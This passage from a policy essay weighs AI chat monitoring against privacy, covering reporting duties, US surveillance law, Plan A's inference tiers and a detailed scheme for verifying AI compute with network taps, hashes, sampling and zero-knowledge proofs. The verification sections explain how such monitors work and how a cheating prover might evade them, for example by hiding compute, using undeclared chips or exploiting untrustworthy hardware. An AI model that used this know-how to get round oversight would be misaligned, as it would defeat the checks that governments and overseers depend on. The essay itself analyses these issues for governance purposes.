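In practice, the checks would make some of the same mistakes. A crime novelist's questions can alarm a human reviewer for the same reason the software flagged them, so the later stages would clear fewer harmless users than the table suggests.

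Human review is affordable. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each of the million flagged users, the work takes about 167,000 hours, which is a year's work for roughly 90 full-time employees. The larger problem is that strangers would read the private conversations of a million harmless people.

If the law made the company report every flag, the police would receive a million names. Spending ten hours on each would occupy more than 5,000 officers for a year, and the 99 dangerous people would be easy to miss among the others. The police would also have a list of a million people who had written something alarming, which a later government could search for its critics. If the law punished companies for missed threats but not for needless reports, they would report almost everything, just as the old rules on terrorist financing encouraged governments to control charities too much.

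A duty to report should therefore begin only after a person has read the conversation and judged that it contains a credible threat to someone's life. The threat should not have to be imminent, since that requirement may have kept the Tumbler Ridge chats from the police. Automated flags can still trigger milder responses, such as refusing to answer, because a million wrongful refusals would do far less harm than a million mistaken police visits.

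This arithmetic is a poor defence of OpenAI's decision in 2025, because staff had already reviewed the account. A user is far more likely to be dangerous if a dozen employees have debated the case than if only a filter has flagged it. The chance may still be low, though, because angry or frightening writing is much more common than murder.

### What US law protects

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, but not against a company that reads its own users' chats. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts companies' access to their users' communications, but de Mello Barreto explains that its exceptions are broad. They cover monitoring in the ordinary course of business and monitoring with users' consent, which companies usually try to secure through a privacy policy.

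The same statute lets a provider give communications to the police if the police use the proper legal process. A provider may also volunteer them if it reasonably believes someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, but it has no clear duty to report the danger. OpenAI's threshold resembles this exception.

The law is less clear on when the government itself may demand chat records. Since *Katz v. United States* in 1967, courts have asked whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in 1970s cases about bank records and dialled phone numbers, people generally lose that expectation once they voluntarily give information to someone else. A person who types a secret into a chatbot has given it to the company, so on a simple reading the Fourth Amendment does not protect it.

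Later rulings favour more protection. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court gave emails held by a provider more protection than ordinary business records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected records of a mobile phone's location even though the phone company held them. De Mello Barreto finds three factors in that ruling:

- how deeply revealing the information is
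- how much of it there is and how many people it covers
- whether collection is inescapable and automatic.

The first factor is strong for chatbot records because people may state their friendships and beliefs outright in a chat, while a location record gives only indirect evidence of them. The second has become stronger since de Mello Barreto's March 2025 commentary, which put ChatGPT's monthly users at 100 million. OpenAI now serves around a billion people. The third is the weakest because people choose what to ask, but it will become stronger as companies build AI into ordinary software and people find it harder to work without it.

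If courts follow *Carpenter*, police would usually need a warrant to obtain someone's chats, and a law requiring blanket monitoring might be unconstitutional. Users can't safely assume that courts will follow it.

### Reporting laws and record-keeping laws

De Mello Barreto proposes learning from two existing laws. The first requires online services to report any child sexual abuse material they find to a national clearinghouse, but does not require them to look for it. That distinction has helped the law survive in court, with one appeals court writing that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". If the government required searches, companies would in effect be searching on its behalf, and the Fourth Amendment could apply.

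A company can avoid its duty under a reporting law by not monitoring what its users do. It could move its models onto users' own devices, or perhaps one day run them on encrypted data that it can't read. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuit may make this more tempting. British Columbia accuses OpenAI of failing to act on what it found, and a company that had never checked would have had nothing to report. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by protecting companies that review a case in good faith and reach the wrong conclusion, though a careless company might use the same protection to escape liability.

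The other model is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep records of customers and transactions, and to report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records and because the rules covered specific kinds of transaction. An AI version could require providers to keep records of particular high-risk requests.

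Since chats reveal more than bank records, de Mello Barreto suggests extra safeguards:

- Automated systems scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure.
- Providers do not send the government unflagged conversations in bulk.
- Providers delete the data after a fixed period unless a warrant preserves it.
- Police may use the data only to prevent catastrophic harm, even if they come across evidence of other crimes.
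- Independent boards watch for function creep, and people can sue if someone improperly accesses or shares their data.

The rule on what police may use would be the hardest to keep. A school shooting is not a catastrophe in this sense, so if the system had found the Tumbler Ridge chats, the police could not have used them. After eight deaths, few legislators would defend that result. Legislators would add mass shootings to the list, and others would then ask to add drug dealing, fraud and "extremism", a word vague enough to cover protesters. Each addition would give more people a reason to censor themselves, as some did after the Snowden disclosures.

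Settling this in advance with separate rules would be safer. One could require providers to keep records of a few kinds of catastrophic request. Another could cover credible threats to life that a human reviewer has confirmed, without requiring providers to scan or store anything more. The statute itself should list what each rule covers, so that an agency could not extend either one on its own.

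### Plan A's three tiers

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a joint American and Chinese slowdown, bases the amount of monitoring on what people use AI for. It divides inference into three tiers:

- Extreme risk covers AI systems that do AI research. They run inside specially controlled research data centres.
- High risk covers work such as building robots or chips, and research that could help someone engineer a pandemic. The data centre must keep logs of what the AI does.
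- Lower risk covers everything else, including chatbots and most office work. These systems may run with zero data retention, though filters can still refuse dangerous requests.

This fits the proportionality test fairly well, because the most personal conversations get the most privacy. Astral Codex Ten presents Plan A as the only way to end the kind of chat monitoring that the Tumbler Ridge case revealed. But without that monitoring, OpenAI's staff would have no record to discuss or give to the police, though a filter could still refuse to describe a shooting.

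The privacy also has limits. Only models behind the frontier may run with true zero data retention. A critical review of the plan, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), reports these worldwide caps:

| Privacy | Maximum computing power, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Zero data retention for consumers | 100,000 |
| "Probabilistic" zero data retention, which suggests that providers keep only a random share | 100 million |
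| No zero data retention | 100 billion |

At those limits, the fully private tier would have one millionth of the computing power of the tier without such privacy. The critic concludes that Plan A's guarantee to consumers is weak.

The caps look less severe when compared with current use. If OpenAI used half of its roughly 1.74 million H100-equivalents for inference at the end of 2025, about 870,000 served around a billion people. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents could serve about 115 million people, and a ninefold gain in efficiency would let them serve the whole billion. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the price of AI output falls about fortyfold a year, so such a gain is plausible. The partly private tier would be more than a hundred times as large as OpenAI's inference capacity in 2025.

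Everyone might be able to have private conversations with an AI as good as those of 2025, but by the 2030s such a model could be far behind the best ones. Someone who wanted the best available advice on a lawsuit or an election campaign might have to accept less privacy.

### Could governments read nearly everything?

Under Plan A, both governments would connect monitoring equipment to the data centres. The critic's main objection is that this would make it technically trivial to read whatever passes through. People may eventually use AI to run companies, design products and plan political campaigns, so "physical access to all AI activity" would expose almost all of society. The critic compares this access to giving the government every file on your computer. Plan A's ban on new open-weight models would make the monitoring hard to avoid.

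A commenter replied that the US government can already, in theory, monitor conversations with any model that runs on a large company's servers, so Plan A takes away only the option of running a new model locally, which few people use. The critic answered that open-weight models also let medium-sized companies keep their work on their own servers and let small firms sell private access. Such options can protect even people who don't use them, as encryption does. If many ordinary people use a private service, using it is not suspicious, and anyone who starts to fear the government can switch to it.

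Another commenter pointed out a more important difference, which is that today the government has to ask a company for conversations and give a reason. Officials can lie about the reason, but the company can still refuse, go to court or tell the press, as Anthropic did when it disagreed with the Pentagon. If officials can read the data directly from the hardware, no company has the chance to resist. This objection is strong if the equipment lets officials read conversations, but much weaker otherwise. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking compliance, would give inspectors only cryptographic commitments, a kind of sealed record, instead of customers' data.

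Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that surveillance would probably be worse under most alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about it. He agreed that governments could start Plan A and later drop its privacy rules, but said the same is true of other plans. He also conceded that Plan A "would still work OK" without the ban on open-weight models and with "a much larger fraction" of inference under zero data retention.

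If the plan works with much more private use, as that concession suggests, the low caps fail the necessity step of the proportionality test unless they add worthwhile safety. They might, because "OK" may not mean equally safe. The two changes also carry different risks. In the same discussion, someone on the plan's side accepted that allowing new open-weight models would probably lead to terrorists engineering pandemics eventually, and hoped that better defences would prevent the worst outcomes. Nobody in the exchange identified a comparable danger from letting more people use filtered models without leaving a record, so the case for raising the privacy caps is much stronger than the case for dropping the ban.

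## Checking compliance without reading the data

Monitoring would intrude much less on privacy if an inspector could confirm that a company had kept a rule without seeing the company's records. Cankaya sets out a detailed plan for this in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI's technical governance team. The plan is for an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China, under which each side might promise to run only approved models or to prevent certain uses of AI.

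The prover must show that it complied, and the verifier checks. Cankaya assumes the worst about both. The prover may be a government and all its companies working together to cheat, and the verifier may be a rival government that hopes to steal models, code or customers' data during the inspection.

### Hashes and commitments

A hash function is a formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to find a second file with the same hash, so a hash can identify a file without describing its contents.

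A company can therefore commit to a record before showing it. Suppose it gives an inspector the hash of Monday's logs, and on Friday the inspector asks for the logs. The company can't hand over an edited version, because its hash wouldn't match. Until Friday, the inspector knows nothing about their contents. The main exception is a very short record, which someone could guess, hash and compare. This is usually prevented by hashing the record together with a random number or as part of a larger block of data.

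### From a request to a verdict

Cankaya's design relies on network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. By default they sit on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. Taps on the much faster links between chips are an optional extra. A user's request would go through these steps:

1. The request enters the servers and the answer comes out. The tap copies both, along with everything else on the cable.
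2. The tap hashes the traffic in batches, without interpreting what it contains, and sends out only the hashes. A glass splitter in the fibre gives the prover and the verifier identical copies. The prover recalculates the hashes to make sure that the tap sent nothing else.
3. The prover keeps the readable records, or enough information to recreate them, and lists what each group of hashes represents, such as an answer to a customer or a file download.
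4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link to a sealed facility inside the prover's data centre.
5. The prover feeds the matching records into the facility. At least three separate computers receive them: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts.
6. Each computer checks that the records match the hashes. It then reruns the computation to see whether the declared model really gives that answer, and screens the result for forbidden uses.
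7. The computers compare their verdicts, and a result leaves the facility only if they agree. If all is well, the verifier gets back little more than the hashes it picked. If not, the result points to the hashes of the suspicious records.

A prover that can't produce a matching record fails the check. If the recomputed answer differs, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them slightly affects the result. The prover must therefore log details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip processed together. Even then, a cosmic ray can flip a bit and cause a mismatch. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as a warning against escalating over ambiguous signals, and wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch.

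The sides need three computers because they are unlikely to find one they both trust. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by altering its chemistry during manufacture, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control experts spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's design, both sides need to trust only simple parts, such as the splitter, which is two glass fibres fused together and can be inspected under an ordinary microscope.

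*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes instead taking the records to a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. One neutral site is easier to protect than a sealed room in every data centre, but confidential data then has to leave the prover's building. Cankaya's design keeps the data in the building, but each additional sealed room is another place where secrets could leak.

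### Why a few hundred samples can be enough

Let *f* be the share of records that break the rule, and *n* the number that the verifier samples. One random record is clean with probability 1 − *f*, so all of them are clean with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. Then:

> chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the records break the rule, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including a violation, and a sample of 459 has a 99% chance. These probabilities do not depend on the size of the archive, so a sample of 300 works as well for a billion records as for a million.

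| Share of records that break the rule | Samples for a 95% chance | Samples for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 300 | 459 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |

This keeps exposure very low. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 chips that answer about 17 billion requests a day. If the verifier samples 300 of those requests, any given request has a 1 in 57 million chance of entering the sealed facility. Someone who sent ten requests a day for a year would have about a 1 in 15,500 chance that the verifier picked one, and even then only the sealed computers would read it.

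Cheating slowly doesn't help the prover much. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 200,000 chips perform about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP a day. If the prover uses 1% of that for forbidden training, a verifier who checks 300 samples a day has a 95% chance of catching it on the first day. If the prover uses only 0.1%, the verifier needs ten days to have the same chance, but by then the prover has done the same amount of forbidden computing, about 6.9 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the 10^24 FLOP above which MIRI's draft treaty bans training.

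The calculation assumes that every record represents the same amount of computing, that the check detects every violation it samples, and that no traffic bypasses the taps. Undeclared chips have no taps, so the verifier still needs a register of chips.

Random sampling is very unlikely to catch rare misuse. If one customer asks 100 questions about building a weapon, a random sample of 300 from 17 billion requests has about a 1 in 570,000 chance of including any of them. A company would still need filters to stop that customer. For the same reason, a foreign verifier could not use random samples to track down a particular dissident, but it could if the rules let it choose which records to examine.

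### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, have different colours. Your friend hides the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You then say whether they were swapped. If you couldn't see a difference, you would guess right half the time, so you would get twenty correct answers in a row only about once in a million tries. Your friend ends up convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red.

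Mathematicians can construct similar proofs about computations. A company could prove that an approved model produced a particular answer without showing the verifier the model's weights or the customer's request. The sealed facility would then be unnecessary, and no computer controlled by the verifier would handle readable data.

These proofs take a lot of computing. One system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds on a single chip to prove that a fairly small language model had processed 2,048 tokens, or pieces of text. Cankaya argues that sampling makes even such slow proofs practical. In the example with 200,000 chips, 100 of them could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the answers were false declarations. For a model 100 times as large, the same assurance would take about 1,000 chips.

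The proofs work with whole numbers, so they do not yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips. Most proof systems also reveal the model's architecture, which a company may consider a trade secret. Whether an answer helps someone commit fraud is much harder to express as a mathematical statement than which model produced it. Cankaya therefore treats the proofs as a possible replacement for the sealed facility once they mature.

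### What other methods reveal

Declarations contain only what the prover chooses to report, which may be false. Inspections and cameras, which need no new technology, show how many chips are in a building and whether anyone moves them, but not what the chips compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that more physical access can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet.

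Cloud companies could also calculate how much computing each customer uses by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the fraction of their capacity used and the time they ran. This would show who the large users are, but not what they are doing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that a customer could spread work over several providers, so the providers would probably have to share information about their customers. The shared database would be a target for misuse.

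Power readings seem attractive because they contain no text, code or names, but they reveal little about what a cheating prover is doing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that even with a meter, declarations and recomputation in place, a prover can hide a lot of work unless the verifier also has sensors on site.

Other methods make a violation difficult rather than trying to observe it. Groups of chips must exchange huge amounts of data to train a large model, but very little to answer text requests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. This group could serve customers but could hardly take part in a large training run. Inspectors would check the cables without seeing any code. The verifier could also fill the servers' memory with random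 data and ask for parts of it back at unpredictable times. If a server answers quickly and correctly, it has little memory left for anything hidden.

On-chip features let the AI chip itself produce evidence of compliance. Secure boot ensures that a chip starts only with approved software. With confidential computing, the chip runs an agreed program on encrypted data and signs the result, so the verifier may learn only a yes or no. In principle, this gives the most precise evidence with the least disclosure. But the verifier has to trust a complicated chip that the prover owns and perhaps made. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a poor security record for such hardware. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Replacing four million flawed AI chips would cost about $120 billion.

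Full access to code and data, which MIRI's draft treaty would require for mid-sized training runs, gives the strongest evidence and reveals the most.

| Method | What the verifier learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data flow | That the limit is in place | Works only for some rules, such as a ban on training |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a statement is true, and usually the model's architecture | Expensive and immature |
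| On-chip features | As little as a yes or no | Both sides must trust the chip |
| Taps, samples and sealed recomputation | Hashes, the rough volume of traffic, and verdicts | The prover must keep readable records |
| Power readings | How hard the chips are working | Weak evidence about hidden work |
| Inspections and cameras | Where the chips are and who handles them | Do not show what the chips compute |
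| Usage totals | How much computing each customer buys | Customers can split their work |
| Declarations | What the prover reports | The report may be false |
| Full access | Code, data and trade secrets | The inspector can steal them |

The best choice depends on the rule. A limit on data flow may be enough to enforce a ban on large training runs, and it exposes nobody's conversations. Enforcing a rule about what people may do with AI requires a person or program to examine what they do. Cankaya thinks coarse measures, such as the total size of a training run, will not stop covert development, so he or she wants a fingerprint of every piece of AI work. In the same draft, Cankaya also asks readers whether this is "trying too much". Under the necessity step of the proportionality test, governments should answer that question before they build the more intrusive system.

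### How close is this to working?

Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. Devices outside the chip, such as taps, might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install. New features inside the chip would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years, because armies will not let rivals examine the weapons closely.

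*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious. It predicts that a determined state could get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers make substantial progress, and it recommends running pilot programmes and then having expert teams try to defeat the methods. The UK's AI Security Institute has already used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing either side's secrets. The partners in that pilot were willing, which made it a much easier case than verification between two rival states.

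Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the edge of a data centre would add less than 0.01% to its cost. For xAI's Colossus 1, which cost about $9.3 billion, the parts for these taps would cost less than $1 million even if traffic were 100 times as heavy as expected. Taps on the links between chips would add roughly 0.2 to 1.5% to the cost of the data centre and could record only samples. The German stock exchange already uses dozens of similar devices to record trading.

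In April 2026, Cankaya was still calling for a working prototype for AI. Researchers have published work on several of the parts this year:

- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for a gateway that would hash all of a cluster's traffic.
- *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that records hashes while a company customises a model, then recomputes small blocks in a secure part of a chip to check that the work was honest.
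- Cankaya has reproduced the exact arithmetic of a small open-weight model, Qwen3 4B, in software that is not yet efficient.
- *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that using secure areas on AI chips to verify their work still needs research before governments can rely on it.

These results make the design more believable, but a system meant to withstand a hostile state needs to survive serious attacks first. Cankaya invites criticism and calls the section on possible attackers under-developed.

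### A government that can open the archive

Under Cankaya's design, a foreign government would receive only hashes and verdicts, which largely answers the objection to Plan A that such a government could read nearly everything people do with AI. But the design does nothing to stop a government from reading its own citizens' conversations, because Cankaya treats a government and its companies as a single prover, and the prover holds the readable records.

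The foreign verifier may inspect only random samples in a sealed room, and may take out only a verdict. These limits don't bind the prover's own government, which can search the whole archive by name if it controls the companies or can legally compel them. Zero-knowledge proofs don't prevent this, because they hide the data from the verifier but leave the prover with its own copy.

The design could make this danger worse, because it gives companies a reason to keep records they would otherwise delete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that storing users' prompts may conflict with data protection law and with the zero data retention that some providers offer. It also estimates that storage adds only about 0.01% to the cost of processing the data, so cost will not discourage anyone from keeping it. Cankaya expects companies could technically store ordinary AI traffic indefinitely.

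The screening software is another risk. The sealed computers can run any program that both sides approve, and Cankaya's examples of forbidden uses include covert influence campaigns. Two governments that dislike dissent might agree to add "extremism" to the forbidden uses. The prover sees the verdicts too, so its government could look up who wrote a flagged request. A few hundred samples a day would catch few dissidents, but that government could run the same software on the entire archive.

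The taps themselves are harder to abuse, because they send out only hashes and nobody can reprogram them. But phone and internet companies already use the underlying technology for legally ordered wiretaps, which Cankaya cites as evidence that taps are practical. About 100 American providers use one such product.

### Keeping fewer records

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests several ways to shrink the archive. Small users could be exempt from storage, and large customers could keep their own logs. Companies could delete records after a few days if nothing looked wrong, or keep only a random sample.

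Keeping a sample looks the most promising for chatbots. If a company answers 17 billion requests a day and keeps one in a million, it stores 17,000 records. If all 17,000 pass the check, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than about 0.02% of the answers broke the rule. The company would delete nearly everyone's conversations before an official could ask for them. It would need to hold everything briefly, perhaps for a day, because the verifier has to choose the sample after the company has committed to the records. Otherwise the company could treat the chosen requests differently.

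Deleting records early has a drawback for safety. Cankaya wants old records to remain available so that inspectors can recheck them with better software, and cheaters would have to worry about methods that nobody has invented yet. This is a good reason to keep records of AI research for years, since they involve few people and the most serious risks, but a much weaker reason to keep a billion people's chats.

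Deletion is also hard to verify, because a company can't prove that no copy exists somewhere else. A government could secretly order a company to keep everything without the foreign verifier noticing.

Encryption would protect citizens better if even the provider couldn't read their conversations. Confidential computing might eventually allow this by holding the keys inside the chip, where the company running the servers can't reach them. But the sealed facility needs readable records to recompute, and the tap would copy only encrypted data. Cankaya lists encrypted traffic among the open problems, and until it is solved, inspectors can check what an AI system did only if someone on the prover's side can read its traffic.

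## Laws, courts and independent watchdogs

Cryptography can hide a company's records from a foreign inspector, but it can't stop a government from ordering the company to disclose them. Preventing that requires legal limits and people with the power to enforce them. Legislators and judges developed most of these limits for wiretaps, police files and tax returns, often after a scandal, so there is a long record of how they work and fail.

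### What the European court required of Britain

Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that British intelligence was copying huge amounts of internet traffic from cables and searching it. Campaigners and journalists took the government to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled on *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* in May 2021. The court held that a state may intercept communications in bulk, but only with "end-to-end safeguards". Officials must consider at every stage whether the intrusion is necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the government must approve the operation at the start, and independent bodies must supervise it and review it afterwards. National law must also set out:

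- the grounds on which officials may authorise bulk interception
- the circumstances in which they may intercept an individual's communications
- the procedure for authorising it
- the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material
- the precautions for passing it to others
- how long interception may last, how long officials may keep the material, and when they must destroy it
- how an independent authority supervises all this, and what it can do about violations
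- how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards, and with what powers.

The court found three faults in Britain's system. A minister approved the warrants, with no independent body involved. Applications did not describe the kinds of search term that analysts would use. Analysts could search for a particular person without first getting approval inside the agency. The court also found that the law violated free expression because it did not adequately protect journalists' confidential material. By then Britain had changed its law so that a senior judge must also approve a minister's warrant.

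In the court's view, the intrusion grows at each stage, from copying traffic to an analyst reading a message. By the same reasoning, an AI agency could keep a list of training runs under fairly light conditions, but would need much stronger approval to open a file on a named person.

### Limits on purpose, and separate agencies

A purpose limit is a clause that lists what officials may use data for. It mainly stops them from reading data about critics, but it can also forbid them from attaching ideological conditions to a licence. The US Privacy Act of 1974, for example, generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their free-speech rights, with a broad exception for authorised law enforcement. In *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues that the Act urgently needs wider coverage and independent oversight.

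A legislature can always change the purposes for which data may be collected or used. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records as a war measure, and the Census Bureau then gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. A milder case involves Section 702, which lets US agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies. When Congress tightened the rules on searching that data in 2024, it also added drug trafficking to the purposes of collection. The surveillance court approved the first collection for that purpose in 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies. This is still function creep, although Congress made the change openly and for a serious reason.

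Separating the monitoring body from the police and intelligence agencies makes selective enforcement harder, because an official who wants to punish a critic needs a second agency to cooperate. In 1949 the Western Allies insisted that West Germany's domestic intelligence agency have no police powers, so that nobody could rebuild the Gestapo.

Exceptions can undo rules that keep agencies' data separate. Since 1976, US law has generally barred the tax authority from sharing people's returns with other agencies. In 2025 the authority agreed to give immigration officials the addresses of people they wanted to deport, relying on an exception for criminal investigations. A federal judge halted the sharing that November.

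### Judges who approve access beforehand

Officials who need a judge's approval to open a critic's records have to give a reason to someone who doesn't work for them. A law could require the same approval before the government cuts anyone off from a service. How much this protects people depends on what the judge can see, as the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court shows.

The Chief Justice picks the eleven members of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court from among the federal district judges. To wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, officials must usually persuade a member of the court that there is probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. The hearings are secret, and the judge normally hears only the government's side.

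From 1979 to 2012 the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court refused 11 of about 34,000 applications, and critics called it a rubber stamp. That figure understates the court's influence, because government lawyers often rewrite or withdraw an application when the court objects. Over three months in 2013, the court counted substantive changes in about a quarter of applications. Later statistics include such outcomes, and in 2018 the court denied 30 of 1,318 applications outright and modified or partly denied about 300 more. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reports that in January 2025 the court turned down an FBI request involving a classified surveillance technique because the bureau had not shown probable cause for each place it wanted to monitor.

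A more serious weakness is that judges depend on what the government tells them. In 2016 and 2017, four judges each approved a warrant to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications, and an FBI lawyer pleaded guilty to altering an email. Since 2024, officials have had to identify and corroborate any information from political sources, and tell the judge about evidence in the target's favour.

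Under Section 702, judges approve the government's procedures, usually once a year, rather than individual targets. By ODNI's count, three orders approving such procedures covered about 350,000 targets in 2025, while the court's 278 orders for individual surveillance covered 606. A judge who only approved an AI agency's procedures once a year would have no way of noticing that one file out of 350,000 belonged to a minister's critic.

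### Deletion dates and access logs

Officials can't read or misuse records that were never collected or have already been deleted. These limits also reduce self-censorship if people believe the deletion is real. But a deletion date can fail if someone else has the power to suspend it. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. The judge issued the order to preserve evidence, not for political reasons, and it lasted until September.

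An access log records who opened which file, when and why. Software can make the log tamper-evident by putting a hash of the previous entry into each new one, so anyone who changes an old entry also has to change every later one. If the agency sends the newest hash to a court each day, the court can detect any later change to the entries it covers. Logs mainly deter staff who want to look up a critic quietly. They are more useful if the people affected can read them. In Estonia, for instance, residents can check online which authorities have looked at their data in many state databases.

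A log cannot be used to check actions that the software does not record. An FBI system had a filter that let staff pick a person from a list of people in contact with a surveillance target and read that person's messages. The bureau did not log these as searches. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* reports that the Justice Department became concerned about the filter in about August 2024.

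### Notice, remedy and whistleblowers

People can challenge secret monitoring only if they learn about it or can complain without proof. US prosecutors must tell defendants when they plan to use evidence from foreign intelligence surveillance, but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted only six criminal proceedings in 2025 in which they gave this notice. People whom officials search but never prosecute usually hear nothing. According to an Electronic Frontier Foundation article republished by Techdirt, they have very few ways to find out.

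Amnesty International's experience in two countries shows how much the rules on complaints matter. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by Amnesty's American branch and others because they could not prove that anyone was monitoring them. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which the Global Network Initiative cites as an example of a remedy, hears complaints from people who only suspect surveillance. In 2015 it found that British intelligence had kept Amnesty's emails for longer than its own rules allowed. The judges in *Big Brother Watch* thought such a remedy might work better than one that depends on notifying people.

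Whistleblowers can expose misuse when the people in charge of the other safeguards are taking part in it or don't know about it. But official channels can be risky. Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency, raised concerns with congressional staff and the Pentagon's inspector general about a surveillance programme that he considered wasteful and bad for privacy. He later spoke to a journalist. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. The case collapsed the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a minor computer offence. The law should therefore protect whistleblowers from prosecution as well as dismissal, and should let staff choose between several recipients in case one is loyal to the official they want to report.

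### An oversight board without a quorum

A judge sees one application at a time, so someone else has to look for patterns across applications, such as repeated investigations of the government's opponents. In the United States, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has five seats and access to classified information, does part of this job. In 2014 it concluded that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records lacked a sound legal basis and had not made a concrete difference in any counterterrorism investigation it reviewed. Congress ended that programme the following year.

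In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving one member, too few for a quorum. Two of them sued, and the case was still unresolved in November 2026. That month, James (2026) warned in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the case could affect other agencies too. The board's staff kept working and published a report on Section 702, but they can't issue findings in the board's name.

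Other American watchdogs are also vulnerable. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended the protection of independent agency members from dismissal, according to Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026). In July 2026, Trump emptied the leadership of the federal election commission that works on voting technology and standards. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms*, reports that career staff could continue the commission's daily work, but the vacancies might affect larger decisions.

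### Did the reforms reduce FBI searches?

The best measured effect of any of these safeguards comes from the FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data. The bureau began tightening its rules in 2021, after the improper searches for protesters and political donors. The 2024 law made many of those changes permanent and added others:

- Staff need approval from a supervisor or lawyer and must write down a reason before each search on an American.
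- The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days.
- Staff may no longer search only for evidence of a crime, with a few exceptions.
- The FBI's deputy director must approve searches that target politicians, political organisations or the media.

Searches on Americans had already fallen to about 57,000 in the year to November 2023. They dropped to 5,518 the next year and then rose to 7,413. ODNI attributes the low numbers largely to technical and policy controls and to staff being careful with the new rules.

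Critics doubt the size of the drop because the figures leave out searches made through the filter. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told CyberScoop that these clearly met the legal definition of a search. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, replied that most would probably have complied with the rules, but conceded that nobody has the data. In March 2026 the surveillance court reportedly ruled that using such a filter to look for Americans counts as a search, and the administration planned to appeal.

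The 87% fall in searches over two years is too large to dismiss, and requirements that slow staff down and make them give a reason are a plausible cause. But the number of searches is a poor measure of political misuse, since one search for the right person can do more harm than a thousand routine ones. The requirements may also reduce safety. According to Gerstell, the Justice Department's inspector general and the oversight board's staff both wondered whether the bureau had become too cautious.

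### What happened when Section 702 expired

An expiry date ends a power unless the legislature votes to renew it, so legislators who want changes can demand them in return for their votes. The 2024 reforms to Section 702 came about this way, as part of a two-year renewal. When that renewal ran out in April 2026, Congress extended the law briefly but could not agree on a longer renewal, so Section 702 lapsed on 12 June for the first time since its creation in 2008.

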